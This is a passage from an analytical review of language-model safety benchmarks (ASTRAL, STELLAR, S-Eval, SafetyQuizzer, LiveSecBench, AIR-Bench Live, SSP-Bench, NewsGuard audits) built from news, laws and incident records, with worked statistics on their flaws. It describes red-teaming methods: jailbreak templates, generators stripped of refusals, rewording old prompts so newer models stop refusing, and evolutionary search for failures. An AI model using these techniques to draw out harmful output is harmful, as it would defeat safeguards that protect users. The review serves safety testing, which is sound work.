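Counting the prompts that mention events after September 2021 would partly make up for the missing log. GPT-3.5's training data ends that month, so the generator almost certainly got later events from another source. The count would give a rough minimum for the share of prompts that used the news, because it would miss any prompt that draws on a recent article without mentioning anything new.

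### One prompt from start to finish

Ugarte and colleagues print a harmless example, a slang prompt about the 2024 US election. Its cell combines the category "controversial topics, politics" with slang and evidence-based persuasion. GPT-3.5 had examples of slang, examples of prompts that cite statistics, and the store of old political prompts. The search presumably returned something about the presidential race. The finished prompt describes Trump as leading with 2% of the votes and Harris as behind him with 4%. It includes the question "What's the deal with these voter vibes?" and another about how to bridge the gap.

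The prompt has the right style and cites figures, as the technique requires, but the figures make no sense because a candidate with 2% cannot be ahead of one with 4%. GPT-3.5 may have misread a two-point lead, or the search may have returned a faulty page, but it is impossible to tell without the search results. The error was unintended, since this cell required evidence, not misrepresentation.

The prompt is also hard to describe as an unsafe request. Although its content is recent and its category is sensitive, it only asks for comment on an election, which a model can provide without harming anyone. The worst likely outcomes are that the model repeats the bad figures or takes sides.

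A quick way to tell the difference is to delete the news from a prompt and see what remains. The election prompt becomes a question about public opinion. Another political example in the tool description asks how to use covert disinformation to win support for Trump's proposal to make Canada the 51st state. Without the proposal, it is still a request for help with covert disinformation, so a model that complies has failed a real safety test.

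Ugarte and colleagues print 11 other prompts to illustrate the styles and techniques, and six of them, like the election prompt, ask for nothing harmful on a plain reading. Two of the six only comment on the treatment of animals, one asks how communities can prevent cruelty to animals, and another asks how to discipline a child without abuse. Four of the 11 do seek something harmful, and the last, about making opioids more effective and less open to abuse, could be read either way. The 11 are not a random sample, and some may come from versions of the tool without search, but Ugarte and colleagues chose them to show unsafe test inputs. If the full set of 1,260 is similar, many of its prompts could hardly draw an unsafe answer from any model.

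### Where the search step can go wrong

News coverage probably contributes to this drift towards ordinary questions. Reporters describe a crime, quote people who condemn it and ask how to prevent the next one. A generator that builds on their article can easily produce a question that a reporter would ask instead of one that a criminal would. Another of the six harmless prompts cites an audit of child-welfare investigations in Maine and asks why the failings continue, as a newspaper editorial might.

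Harmless prompts lower the measured unsafe rate without making the model safer. Suppose 40 of the 90 prompts in a category are harmless, and the model answers 10 of the 50 harmful ones unsafely. Its unsafe rate on harmful prompts is 20%, but the tester reports 10 ÷ 90, or 11%. If using search produces more harmless prompts, the reported rate could stay the same even when the news makes the harmful prompts more effective.

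The o3-mini tests offer indirect evidence that search made ASTRAL's prompts milder. Arrieta and colleagues ran three versions of the November 2024 prompts. OpenAI's apparent input filter blocked 762 of the 1,260 prompts (60%) that GPT-3.5 wrote from stored and worked examples alone, but only 565 of the 1,260 (45%) that GPT-3.5 wrote with search as well. However, the prompts may have been just as harmful, and the filter may have failed to recognise the harm among unfamiliar names and events. Reading a random sample of the unblocked prompts would show which explanation is right.

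The generator's safety training can also weaken prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to refuse harmful requests, and ASTRAL uses it to write prompts about child abuse and terrorism. If GPT-3.5 refuses, the published algorithm would send the refusal to the model under test as a test input, and a polite reply would count as a safe answer. Ugarte and colleagues do not report how often GPT-3.5 refused or how the program handled refusals.

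Partial compliance is harder to detect than refusal. The prompt about disciplining a child without abuse reads as if the generator had to write something for the child-abuse category and avoided the harm. Ugarte and colleagues found that models were safer on child abuse and discrimination than on other subjects, which they suggest could be due to the importance of these categories. Unusually mild prompts would produce the same pattern. Sorokin and colleagues used a different generator for their own safety test. It was Dolphin 3, an open model adapted to refuse very little, which should largely avoid the problem.

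Search results can also be irrelevant, old or false, and GPT-3.5 is poorly suited to detecting this because its training data doesn't cover events after 2021. Arrieta and colleagues print several of the November 2024 prompts, including one about a "recent ruling" on Trump's eligibility for the 2024 primary. The US Supreme Court had decided that question in March, eight months earlier. Another prompt refers to "today's BBC News", which was out of date by the time they sent the prompt to o3-mini in January 2025. Testers could prevent errors like the BBC one by having the generator write out dates in full.

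Some of the false statements come from the persuasion techniques rather than the search. Misrepresentation, for which the tester deliberately requests false facts, accounts for a fifth of the grid. Appeals to experts can also lead to made-up claims. One published prompt describes Theodore Kaczynski, the American bomber who died in 2023, as a frequently cited expert with a "latest book", before turning to news about Latin America.

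A test prompt with a false premise can still be useful, since real users believe false things too and the model's answer may be harmful. But a prompt about an event that never took place doesn't show how a model handles new events. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about fresh content needs to be able to match each prompt with a real article.

Some categories will have less usable news than others. Politics produces new stories every day, while many news organisations deliberately leave the details out of reports on suicide. The grid requires 90 prompts from each category regardless. When a search finds nothing suitable, GPT-3.5 can still write a prompt from the old examples, but only its wording can be new. The results will look complete even so, which is why testers should count the prompts with fresh content in each category before they attribute any result to the news.

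In categories with plenty of news, a few stories can account for many of the prompts. The grid spreads prompts evenly across categories, but not across subjects within a category. Ugarte and colleagues noticed that many of their political prompts were about the US election. Arrieta and colleagues generated a second suite from January 2025, with 15 prompts per cell and 6,300 in total. The news at the time included Trump's inauguration and the ceasefire in Gaza, and many of the prompts referred to Trump's pardons for people involved in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. The 450 politics prompts made up 7% of the suite but drew 29 of the 55 confirmed unsafe answers. Much of the overall result may therefore depend on how o3-mini handled a few stories.

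Like the near-copies in AdvBench, prompts about the same story carry less information than independent ones. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number about each event, and r is the correlation between the results of two prompts about the same event. Suppose 450 political prompts cover ten events equally, so that m is 45, and r is 0.05. The result is about as precise as one from 140 independent prompts. Writing 900 prompts about the same ten events would raise that figure to about 165, while spreading the original 450 over twenty events would raise it to about 215. A tester can therefore get a more precise result by limiting the number of prompts per event, and perhaps by spreading the searches over several weeks.

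Dropping the politics category would not remove every prompt about a dominant news story. One prompt that Ugarte and colleagues print starts from the rise of diverse presidential candidates and then disparages ethnic groups, so it would fit just as well under discrimination.

### Later versions

ASTRAL's developers have changed how the tool is packaged more than how it works. In the version that Ugarte and colleagues described in June 2025, three separate services generate the prompts, run them and judge the responses. Testers can run the generator alone, then read the prompts and remove the harmless ones before testing a model. This would fix several of the problems above, though it would take some manual work. The generator still depends on OpenAI's assistants and on Tavily.

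In their first paper, Ugarte and colleagues said they wanted to add more languages and to use the unsafe answers from one round of testing to guide the next. Sorokin and colleagues have since built the second idea into STELLAR. They describe it as "search-based" testing, which here means searching for combinations of features that make a model fail rather than searching the web.

STELLAR uses an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 20 random combinations of features, such as subject, style and rate of misspelling, and has a language model turn each into a prompt. A judge then scores the tested model's answers. The program favours the combinations that came closest to producing a failure, swaps features between them, changes a few at random and tries again. It also removes prompts that are too similar to one another, a step that ASTRAL's published algorithm lacks. Sorokin and colleagues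 report that STELLAR found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the methods they compared it with, including ASTRAL. That average also covers two navigation assistants for cars, and it does not measure the value of news.

A program that keeps returning to what worked will tend to find the same failure many times. The team's follow-up paper, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), therefore also rewards prompts that differ from earlier failures. This version found fewer failures than the plain search but a wider range of them. Both versions concentrate on a model's weak points, so their rates of unsafe responses, like those from other prompts picked for difficulty, do not apply to harmful requests in general.

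The generators in both of these newer tools retrieve stored examples instead of news, as ASTRAL does without Tavily. A tester could add a web search to STELLAR, but would have to keep the retrieved articles fixed during each run. Otherwise, slang might appear to work better than technical terms only because the slang prompts happened to draw on a more provocative story.

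## Other safety tests built from current events

ASTRAL's generator can search the web while it writes test prompts. Other developers use slower methods to keep their tests current. Some crawl websites to build a data store for the generator or retrieve news events for it, and others have people follow developments and prepare the prompts. These methods leave more time to check a prompt before using it to test a model, but someone has to repeat the work, and that doesn't always happen.

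### S-Eval: a test that can be updated

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed an early design of this kind, *S-EVAL*, at Zhejiang University and the technology company Alibaba. They divided harmful requests into 102 narrow risks, using national policies on language models, companies' content rules and criminology research. They then crawled websites for material on these risks and organised it into keywords, documents and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts).

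The generator is a version of Alibaba's open model Qwen-14B-Chat. Yuan and colleagues deliberately trained away its refusals, because ordinary models tend to decline to write harmful prompts or to write poor ones. It can write a prompt in three ways:

- **From a definition:** the tester describes a risk, and the generator writes requests that fit the description.
- **From crawled material:** the generator receives facts about the risk and builds a request on them.
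- **By rewriting:** the generator makes an old request less blunt, for example by moving a question about drug production into an academic chemistry discussion.

When a new kind of investment fraud appears, a tester can define it for the generator or add reports about it to the store. Either should produce new content without retraining the generator. Writing a definition is quicker, but it supplies only the details the tester thought to include. Rewriting an old fraud prompt changes only its wording. Yuan and colleagues use rewriting partly to make prompts effective again after newer models have learned to refuse them.

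S-Eval describes its process as fully automated, but that is true only of running it. To build it, professional content reviewers wrote or adapted the first prompts, and people checked the judge's training data. During generation, a selection step removes harmless prompts and near-copies, but it evidently misses a lot, since Zhu and colleagues later found redundancy in S-Eval.

The update log on the *S-Eval Leaderboard* (2024) lists four releases of prompts between May and October 2024, which brought the total to 20,000 plain prompts in Chinese and English and 200,000 jailbreak versions of them. It lists no new prompts after that. In March 2025 the developers divided the existing prompts into sets of different sizes. In October 2025, when the full collection had been public for almost a year, they added results for newer models and released a new judge.

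Judging by its developers' log, S-Eval has been a static dataset since October 2024, although they still say they are actively expanding it. Its design would allow live test generation.

### SafetyQuizzer: news events in less obvious questions

Developers of Chinese-language tests also had a problem with blunt questions. *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards* (2024) reports that six mainstream models easily refused 90% of the questions in Do-Not-Answer, an earlier English dataset. The dataset was therefore close to saturated. The researchers translated it into Mandarin, adapted it to China and added questions on regional subjects, but the new dataset was also a fixed list.

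*SafetyQuizzer* (Shi, Jing and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid both blunt and outdated test questions. It retrieves recent real-world events, and a language model fine-tuned for the task works them into Chinese-language questions. The model also uses jailbreak templates, which are ready-made ways of presenting a harmful request, to produce questions that are only subtly offensive and therefore harder to recognise.

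Shi and colleagues report two results. Models declined SafetyQuizzer's questions significantly less often than those in other benchmarks, while the attack success rate, which measures how often questions draw harmful answers, was comparable. The first result sounds like evidence of more unsafe behaviour, but a model that doesn't decline a question may still answer it safely, for instance by explaining why a rumour is false. Here is an invented example with 100 questions of each kind:

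| Response | Blunt questions | Subtle questions |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 70 | 40 |
| Answered safely | 10 | 40 |
| Answered unsafely | 20 | 20 |

The share of declined questions falls by 30 points, but the unsafe rate is 20% in both columns, so the model answered 30 more questions without giving more unsafe answers. This is useful to know because a chatbot that refuses every delicate question about the news isn't very helpful, but the subtle questions are no better at finding unsafe behaviour.

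The conclusion changes if the attack success rate is a share of answered questions only. The rate for the blunt questions would then be 20 out of 30, or 67%. To match it, 40 of the model's 60 answers to the subtle questions would have to be unsafe, which would double the unsafe rate to 40% of all subtle questions asked. The same two headline results could therefore mean that the new questions reveal no extra unsafe behaviour or twice as much, depending on the denominator.

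News can also reduce refusals by making questions harmless, as it may have done with some of ASTRAL's questions. SafetyQuizzer's comparable attack success rate is some evidence that this did not happen to many of its questions. If it had, the rate should have fallen, unless the remaining questions had become more effective at drawing unsafe answers.

Comparing SafetyQuizzer with other benchmarks cannot isolate the effect of using current events, because SafetyQuizzer also uses a different question generator and jailbreak templates. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower refusal rate to the generator and templates. They claim only that the events make the test more adaptable, which is plausible. To measure the effect of recent events on safety, a tester could keep the generator and templates the same and substitute events from several years ago.

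The templates also make SafetyQuizzer partly a jailbreak test, so its unsafe rate would be a poor estimate of how often a model responds unsafely when an ordinary user asks about the news.

SafetyQuizzer is a program, not a list of questions, so its questions can be as recent as the events a tester gives it. The code is public, which lets other researchers update the test without waiting for a new release.

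### LiveSecBench: dated releases and human checking

*LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is another Chinese-language test, but its developers renew the questions themselves and keep them private. The team, from four Chinese universities and the company IntokenTech, ranks models in dated releases. It ranked 22 models in v251030 (October 30, 2025) and 57 in v251215 (December 2025).

Li and colleagues argue that translated English tests miss many of the risks in Chinese. A harmful request may depend on an idiom, a local taboo or a pun on words that sound alike, and a translation often loses the intent of the original attack.

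They also call AI safety "event-driven", but the events they mean are mainly new attacks on models and new uses of them. The sources they name for the October release are academic datasets, online discussions of jailbreaks and real examples of bad answers, not news. A question from such sources may be newly worded but about an old subject, so a release date shows when the latest revision was made but gives little indication of how recent the subjects are.

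People did much more of the checking than in S-Eval. They filtered, rewrote and validated every question by hand, and native Chinese speakers reviewed the prompts. Each question had to reproducibly expose a weakness in at least one mainstream model. This should remove most of the harmless prompts that weaken ASTRAL's results, but it also makes the questions harder than those in ordinary use.

The October release covers six dimensions:

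- **Legality:** whether the model refuses content that Chinese regulations prohibit.
- **Ethics:** whether its answers contain discrimination, insults or other breaches of social norms.
- **Factuality:** whether it admits ignorance when asked about obscure details.
- **Privacy:** whether it reveals personal information or tries to obtain it from the user.
- **Adversarial robustness:** whether it resists jailbreaks.
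- **Reasoning safety:** whether the reasoning it writes before its answer is harmful, even if the answer is safe.

Only the first four have their own questions. The last two reuse those questions, so a flaw in one question can affect several scores.

The legality dimension includes subversion and secession alongside terrorism and gambling. A high score means a model complies with Chinese rules, some of which restrict political speech that is legal elsewhere. That standard suits a company that offers a chatbot in China, but a tester in another country might count some of the same refusals as faults. Two American models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, nevertheless scored highest for legality.

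Li and colleagues cite LiveBench, a test of general ability, as an example of how to keep a benchmark current. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, LiveBench's developers replace about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole test is renewed roughly every six months. Li and colleagues gave a date for their next release but did not commit to a regular interval or a set share of new questions. Instead, they said they would remove questions that most mainstream models can reliably handle.

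The dimensions change too. In October, Li and colleagues planned to add image generation and the safety of agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) in the next release. Adding these to the existing six dimensions would have made eight, but that release has five. A model's overall score may therefore change between releases because the test covers different things.

Keeping the questions secret reduces the risk of contamination but doesn't remove it. Developers who submit a model get a detailed report on its weaknesses, with case studies. They could use the report to train the model narrowly on similar questions. Outsiders could not check for this, because they cannot see the questions or write a comparable set.

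### What an Elo score can say about safety

LiveSecBench's ranking uses the *Elo* system, which comes from chess. Each model has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model will beat the other:

expected result for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

If A is rated 1,600 and B 1,400, A's expected result is 0.76, or a 76% chance of winning. After each match, the program updates A's rating like this:

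new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

The actual result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far one match can move a rating. With a K of 32, a common choice in chess, A gains about 8 points if it beats B, the weaker model, and loses about 24 if B wins. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

For each dimension, Li and colleagues divide the questions randomly into five groups and run one round of matches on each. They pair models with similar ratings that have not yet met. Some of the October scores, which they report on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 100, were these:

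| Model | Overall | Legality | Ethics | Reasoning safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 77.3 | 83.4 | 80.7 | no score |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9 | 59.3 | 85.6 | 47.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.5 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.5 | 41.6 | 27.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8 | 28.3 | 28.0 | no score |

The scores are relative, so GPT-4o mini's 21.8 is not the percentage of questions that it answered safely. The 22 overall scores average almost exactly 50, as do the ten scores for reasoning safety, which is what one would expect of a relative scale. Every point that one model gains comes from another, so the average stays the same whether the models are all very safe or all very dangerous.

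The gap between two Elo scores doesn't reveal the gap between two unsafe rates either. Suppose a safe answer beats an unsafe one, and the judge ignores questions on which both models do equally well. If the models fail independently of each other, two very different pairs can produce nearly the same result:

| | Unsafe rate of A | Unsafe rate of B | Share of decided questions that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
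| First pair | 1% | 3% | 75% |
| Second pair | 25% | 50% | 75% |

In both pairs, A would end up about 190 Elo points ahead of B, but choosing A over B prevents 2 unsafe answers per 100 questions in the first pair and 25 in the second. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know which case applies, and can't work that out from the Elo score.

A model's score can also change while the model stays the same. It may rise if several weak models join the ranking, because the model will win more matches, and it may fall if a developer releases a much safer model. A higher score in a later release is therefore not proof of progress. Even raw unsafe rates from LiveSecBench would be hard to compare over time, because its developers remove questions once most models can handle them.

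An Elo ranking does have an advantage when models score close to the maximum, because a judge who would label two answers safe may still be able to say which is safer. Pairwise comparison can therefore distinguish models whose unsafe rates are nearly the same. An Elo ranking is also a reasonable way to choose among the models it includes, provided that the differences between them are larger than the noise.

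The rankings could be quite noisy. With 22 models and five rounds, each dimension includes only 55 of the 231 possible pairings. A different random division of the questions would change the matches, and perhaps the order of models with close scores. GPT-5 mini's 0.4-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them.

The overall score also leaves out reasoning safety, where DeepSeek-R1 did far worse than Claude Haiku 4.5. That omission could matter more than the difference in overall rank for a service that shows users the model's reasoning.

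Li and colleagues could avoid most of these problems by publishing an unsafe rate next to each Elo score. They already collect every model's answers to all the questions, so a judge would only need to label each answer on its own. The rates would still apply only to deliberately difficult questions, but readers would know whether the top model fails on 1% of them or 40%.

### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

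NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, runs a much smaller test that follows the news more closely. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) for May tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on 10 false claims then spreading online. An answer counts as unsafe if it repeats the claim as true.

The claims come from a database that NewsGuard maintains. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that the company writes three kinds of prompt. For an invented claim that a mayor has banned bicycles, a neutral prompt could be "Has the mayor banned bicycles?" and a leading prompt could be "Why did the mayor ban bicycles?" A malicious prompt could be a request for a news report about the ban, meant to spread the claim.

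NewsGuard's design avoids one of ASTRAL's main weaknesses. Each prompt is based on a specific claim that people have identified and checked, so a tester knows what is new about it and what a correct answer should contain. However, ten claims with three prompts each produce only 30 answers per chatbot, compared with ASTRAL's 1,260. NewsGuard also went from monthly audits in 2025 to quarterly ones in 2026.

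NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that the leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The Decoder adds that the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period, as they gained live web search. With those figures, it is possible to work out the rest:

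| Measure | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim or gave no answer | 49% | 35% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots became much worse by the first measure but improved by the fourth. NewsGuard has used both. Its report for June 2025 counted non-answers as failures and gave a "fail rate" of 40% (NewsGuard, 2025). In an earlier audit of Russian propaganda, covered in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, the company put non-answers in the same category as debunking.

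Either choice is defensible, because a refusal to discuss the news spreads no falsehood but leaves the user without an answer. Most tests of harmful requests count refusals as safe, and by that standard the rise from 18% to 35% is the relevant result. Much of that rise seems to come from chatbots answering questions they used to avoid, since the false share of the answers they gave rose by only 9 points.

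Web search also makes an audit's results depend on both the chatbot and what is online on the day of the test. NewsGuard observes that false claims often spread during breaking news before reliable reports appear, and that chatbots then pick them up. The same chatbot might repeat a false claim on Monday and debunk it on Friday, after reporters have investigated it.

The samples are too small to support a detailed ranking. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) reports that in August 2025, Pi repeated false claims in 57% of its answers and Perplexity in 47%. That is 17 and 14 answers out of 30, a difference of three answers, or 10 percentage points. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 25 points. The real margin could be wider, since answers to the three prompts about the same claim tend to succeed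 or fail together.

Averaging over ten chatbots gives about 300 answers, but they all concern the same few claims. Suppose the average false rate varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten claims, the calculation is:

- One audit: standard error = 20 ÷ √10 = 6.3 points
- Difference between two audits: √(6.3² + 6.3²) = 8.9 points
- 95% margin: 1.96 × 8.9 = 17.5 points

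On that assumption, chance differences in which claims were circulating could just about explain the whole 17-point rise. NewsGuard reported a lower rate, more than 28%, for January 2026, and the same caution applies to that fall. An average over several audits would be better evidence of a trend than a comparison of two months. Adding claims would improve precision more than adding chatbots.

The rate applies only to prompts about claims that NewsGuard already knew to be false, including malicious prompts that ask for misinformation. News coverage can exaggerate what the rate means. Dataconomy's headline, for example, could give the impression that a third of everything chatbots say is false. A separate rate for neutral prompts would better reflect the risk for someone who wants to know if a story is true.

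NewsGuard's results also depend on which claims it chooses. A falsehood that many websites repeat and few correct will fool more chatbots than one with a prominent rebuttal. Because NewsGuard rates news sources, it also has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots rely on bad ones. The audits are still worth considering, but they would be more trustworthy if independent researchers selected some of the claims and graded a sample of the answers.

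The results also vary by language. In a NewsGuard audit in seven languages, the ten leading chatbots had fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). Those rates include non-answers, but the chatbots also repeated more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. This supports Li and colleagues' case for testing in Chinese directly, since results on English prompts may make a model look better than it is.

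## Safety tests built from new laws and incident records

Developers now generate safety test inputs from new regulations and AI incident records. A regulation names conduct that a government wants to prevent, and an incident record describes harm that an AI system has allegedly caused. Anyone who builds a test from the news has to decide which stories matter, and governments and the volunteers who record AI failures have already done part of that work.

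### From a regulation to a test prompt

The static dataset *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) takes its list of risks from eight government frameworks from the European Union, the United States and China, and from 16 policies from nine AI companies. Its developers arranged the risks in a four-level tree, with 4 broad areas, 16 groups, 45 smaller groups and 314 specific risks. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), the developers planned to update the list but had no mechanism for adjusting the test as people's use of models changed.

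*AIR-BENCH Live*, published in July 2026, largely automates the updates to the list. The program works like this:

1. **Crawl:** it searches 16 official sources, including Congress.gov, the EU AI Office, China's internet regulator and NIST, the US standards agency.
2. **Extract:** GPT-5.4-mini picks out clauses that may be relevant, translates them into English and records the source and date of each.
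3. **Filter:** a keyword filter keeps clauses that name a concrete harm, such as fraud or weapons, and drops text about committees and procedures. A language model then checks that a tester could provoke the harm with a prompt, and a person reviews what is left.
4. **Match:** GPT-5.4-mini splits each clause into separate risks. The program takes each risk down the tree, choosing a branch at every level, until it either finds the same risk or proposes a new one. It then checks the proposal against the whole list, in case the risk is already on another branch, and a person reviews the result.
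5. **Write:** GPT-5.4-mini drafts eight prompts for each risk.

Suppose a new rule requires companies to stop their systems from helping anyone steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The program might follow the tree to system risks, then security, then confidentiality. If no risk under confidentiality covers stealing weights, the program proposes a new one, which a person can accept or reject.

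The writing step uses a generator, a critic and a refiner. The generator drafts each prompt in the voice of a different invented person, picked at random from a public collection, so that the wording varies. The critic, the larger model GPT-5.4, comments on whether the harmful intent is clear, the situation concrete and the language natural. The refiner, again GPT-5.4-mini, rewrites the prompt to address the criticism, and the two repeat this once or twice. The program also removes words such as "fictional" and "hypothetical". It keeps five prompts per risk, which a person can choose, and makes a version of each that opens with an appeal to authority. Another model then translates everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

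The critic requires clear harmful intent, which should prevent much of the drift towards harmless questions that weakens ASTRAL. However, the published procedure doesn't give the generator any news, so a prompt about an old risk, such as fraud, gets new wording without new content.

### What 31 clauses added

The first update added 21 risks, which brought the total to 335. The new risks include theft of model weights, cyber attacks that an AI system carries out by itself, fake media in elections and violations of children's privacy. The program drew them from 31 clauses in documents dated 2024 to 2026. Seventeen of the clauses came from the United States, six from China, and the rest from Canada, the EU, the UK and international bodies.

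Ten of the 17 American clauses come from NIST's Generative AI Profile, which is voluntary guidance, not law. NIST published it in July 2024, the same month that *AIR-Bench 2024* appeared, so almost a third of the new material was two years old when it reached the test. The delay is weak evidence of how fast the program could be, since someone could run it every week, but a new entry on the list is not necessarily a recent development.

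The program can only add specific risks under the existing smaller groups, so a person still has to make any larger change to the tree. It also doesn't read company policies, even though these were two thirds of the documents behind the original list. Its developers don't say how many relevant clauses it missed. A lawyer could estimate that by reading a sample of the crawled documents and marking the clauses that should have led to a test.

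### A lower score with several possible causes

The developers tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts, two per risk in each of the four languages. A judge gave each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. The *safety score* is the mean of these marks. A model that evades every request and one that refuses half and fully complies with the rest both score 0.5, so the score doesn't convert directly into an unsafe rate.

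To compare old and new prompts, the developers used the same judge and scoring for both and counted only English. The mean score over the 14 models fell by 0.06, but the changes varied widely:

| Model | Change | 2024 prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
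| GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.05 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mistral Large | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.14 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The two perfect scores don't measure the models' own behavior, because input filters blocked every new prompt before it reached GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. This is surprising, since the test includes requests for professional advice that several other models answered every time. The filters may be very broad, or they may have reacted to something other than the individual prompt, such as an account that kept sending harmful requests. A few harmless prompts from the same account would have helped to settle this, but the developers did not measure how often the filters blocked harmless requests.

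Without those two models, the average fall is 0.07. Kimi K2 and the two DeepSeek models account for more than half of that fall. With 670 English prompts, each new score has a margin of error of up to 0.04, so the smallest changes, including the rise for Llama 3.3 70B, could be due to chance.

*AIR-BENCH Live* reports the largest falls in score among the more compliant models, which is true only if compliance is judged by the new scores. On the 2024 prompts, Kimi K2 was the second-safest of the 12 models that the filters did not shield, and DeepSeek V3.2 was near the middle. Across the 12, the correlation between a model's old score and its change is about 0.07, so the old scores were almost no help in predicting which models would do worse.

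It would be natural to credit the lower scores to new laws, but the numbers rule that out as the main cause. The 21 new risks supply only 6.3% of the prompts. The mean score on the old prompts was 0.71. If every model had complied fully with every prompt about a new risk and scored as before on everything else, the mean would have fallen by

0.063 × 0.71 = 0.045

The actual fall was 0.061, larger than this extreme case allows. For DeepSeek V3.2, the new risks could explain a fall of at most 0.04, but its score fell by 0.20, so most of its fall must come from prompts about risks already on the list.

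The developers had rewritten all of those prompts. The new ones are more realistic, state the harmful purpose more clearly and no longer use the stylised dialects of the originals. Half of the sample also opens with an appeal to authority. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores. Separate results for the 314 old risks and the 21 new ones would be more informative, and other researchers could produce them because the dataset is public.

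A correct score can still be hard to interpret when a test takes its risks from rules. Models did worst on automated decision-making and on advice in heavily regulated industries. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.21 on the first and 0.42 on the second, and many others scored below 0.10. Regulators restrict who may give medical or financial advice and how, but a sensible answer to a question about savings may harm nobody. Like the legal advice category in SORRY-Bench, these categories measure compliance with a particular rule, so a tester who cares mainly about harm may want to leave them out.

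### From incident records to test prompts

SSP-Bench, the test by Deniz and colleagues discussed earlier, draws on AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a public collection of reports about AI systems. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the collection held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues in September 2024.

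For each category of harm, a program retrieves some incidents and passes them to the generator together with older harmful prompts. In one example from Deniz and colleagues, the generator must write eight prompts about impersonation, given three older prompts, such as a request for a phishing email, and three incidents. It must write direct requests of one to three sentences that draw on the incidents without copying them.

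One of those incidents is a fraud, reported by newspapers in 2019, in which criminals faked the voice of a company's chief executive and obtained $243,000 from a British energy firm. An incident collection keeps its old entries, and the published procedure sets no age limit, so a prompt based on an incident may contain nothing new. To test new harms, a program would have to select incidents by date.

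The finished prompts may also keep little of the incident. Deniz and colleagues print three examples, and none refers to a recognisable event. Two ask the model to imagine a fictional situation, which the instruction forbids. These may come from a later step that rewrites prompts in eight ways. That step produced 938 of the 1,768 prompts in the final test, and the other 830 come directly from the incident step. When the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), where the team works, describes the public version of the test, it says that a generator expands seed topics into prompts and does not mention incidents.

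### Checks on the prompts

The program keeps a prompt only after confirming that it belongs to the intended subject area, that the source material supports its label as harmful, and that another language model rates its quality highly enough. Two people independently labelled a random 200 of the final prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline, and agreed on 93.5% of them.

High agreement doesn't mean that the prompts were all unsafe, since two people can also agree that a prompt is harmless. Deniz and colleagues do not give the number of prompts with each label, but their other statistic allows a rough estimate. *Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

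kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

A kappa of 0.85 with observed agreement of 0.935 implies chance agreement of about 0.57. If the two annotators used each label at similar rates, the most common of the three labels covered roughly two thirds to three quarters of the prompts. So the annotators probably judged at least a quarter of the prompts borderline or safe, even if "unsafe" was the most common label. Borderline prompts have a place in a safety test, but a model that discusses one in general terms may be doing nothing wrong.

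### How the program chooses difficult prompts

While the generator works, three small models from different companies, which Deniz and colleagues call the *steering panel*, answer every candidate prompt. The program has the generator make the next batch harder if the panel handles too many prompts safely, and easier if it handles too few. The program also discards prompts that all three models refuse or all three comply with, because those prompts do little to distinguish the models.

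A separate and larger panel then answers all 4,656 surviving candidates, and the program scores each on four qualities. *Difficulty* is the share of models that fail. *Separability* measures disagreement: if p is the share of models that respond safely, separability is p × (1 − p). *Diversity* favours prompts unlike the others already chosen, and *novelty* favours prompts unlike those in static datasets. With ten models on the panel, the first two qualities would work out like this:

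| Models that respond safely | Difficulty | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

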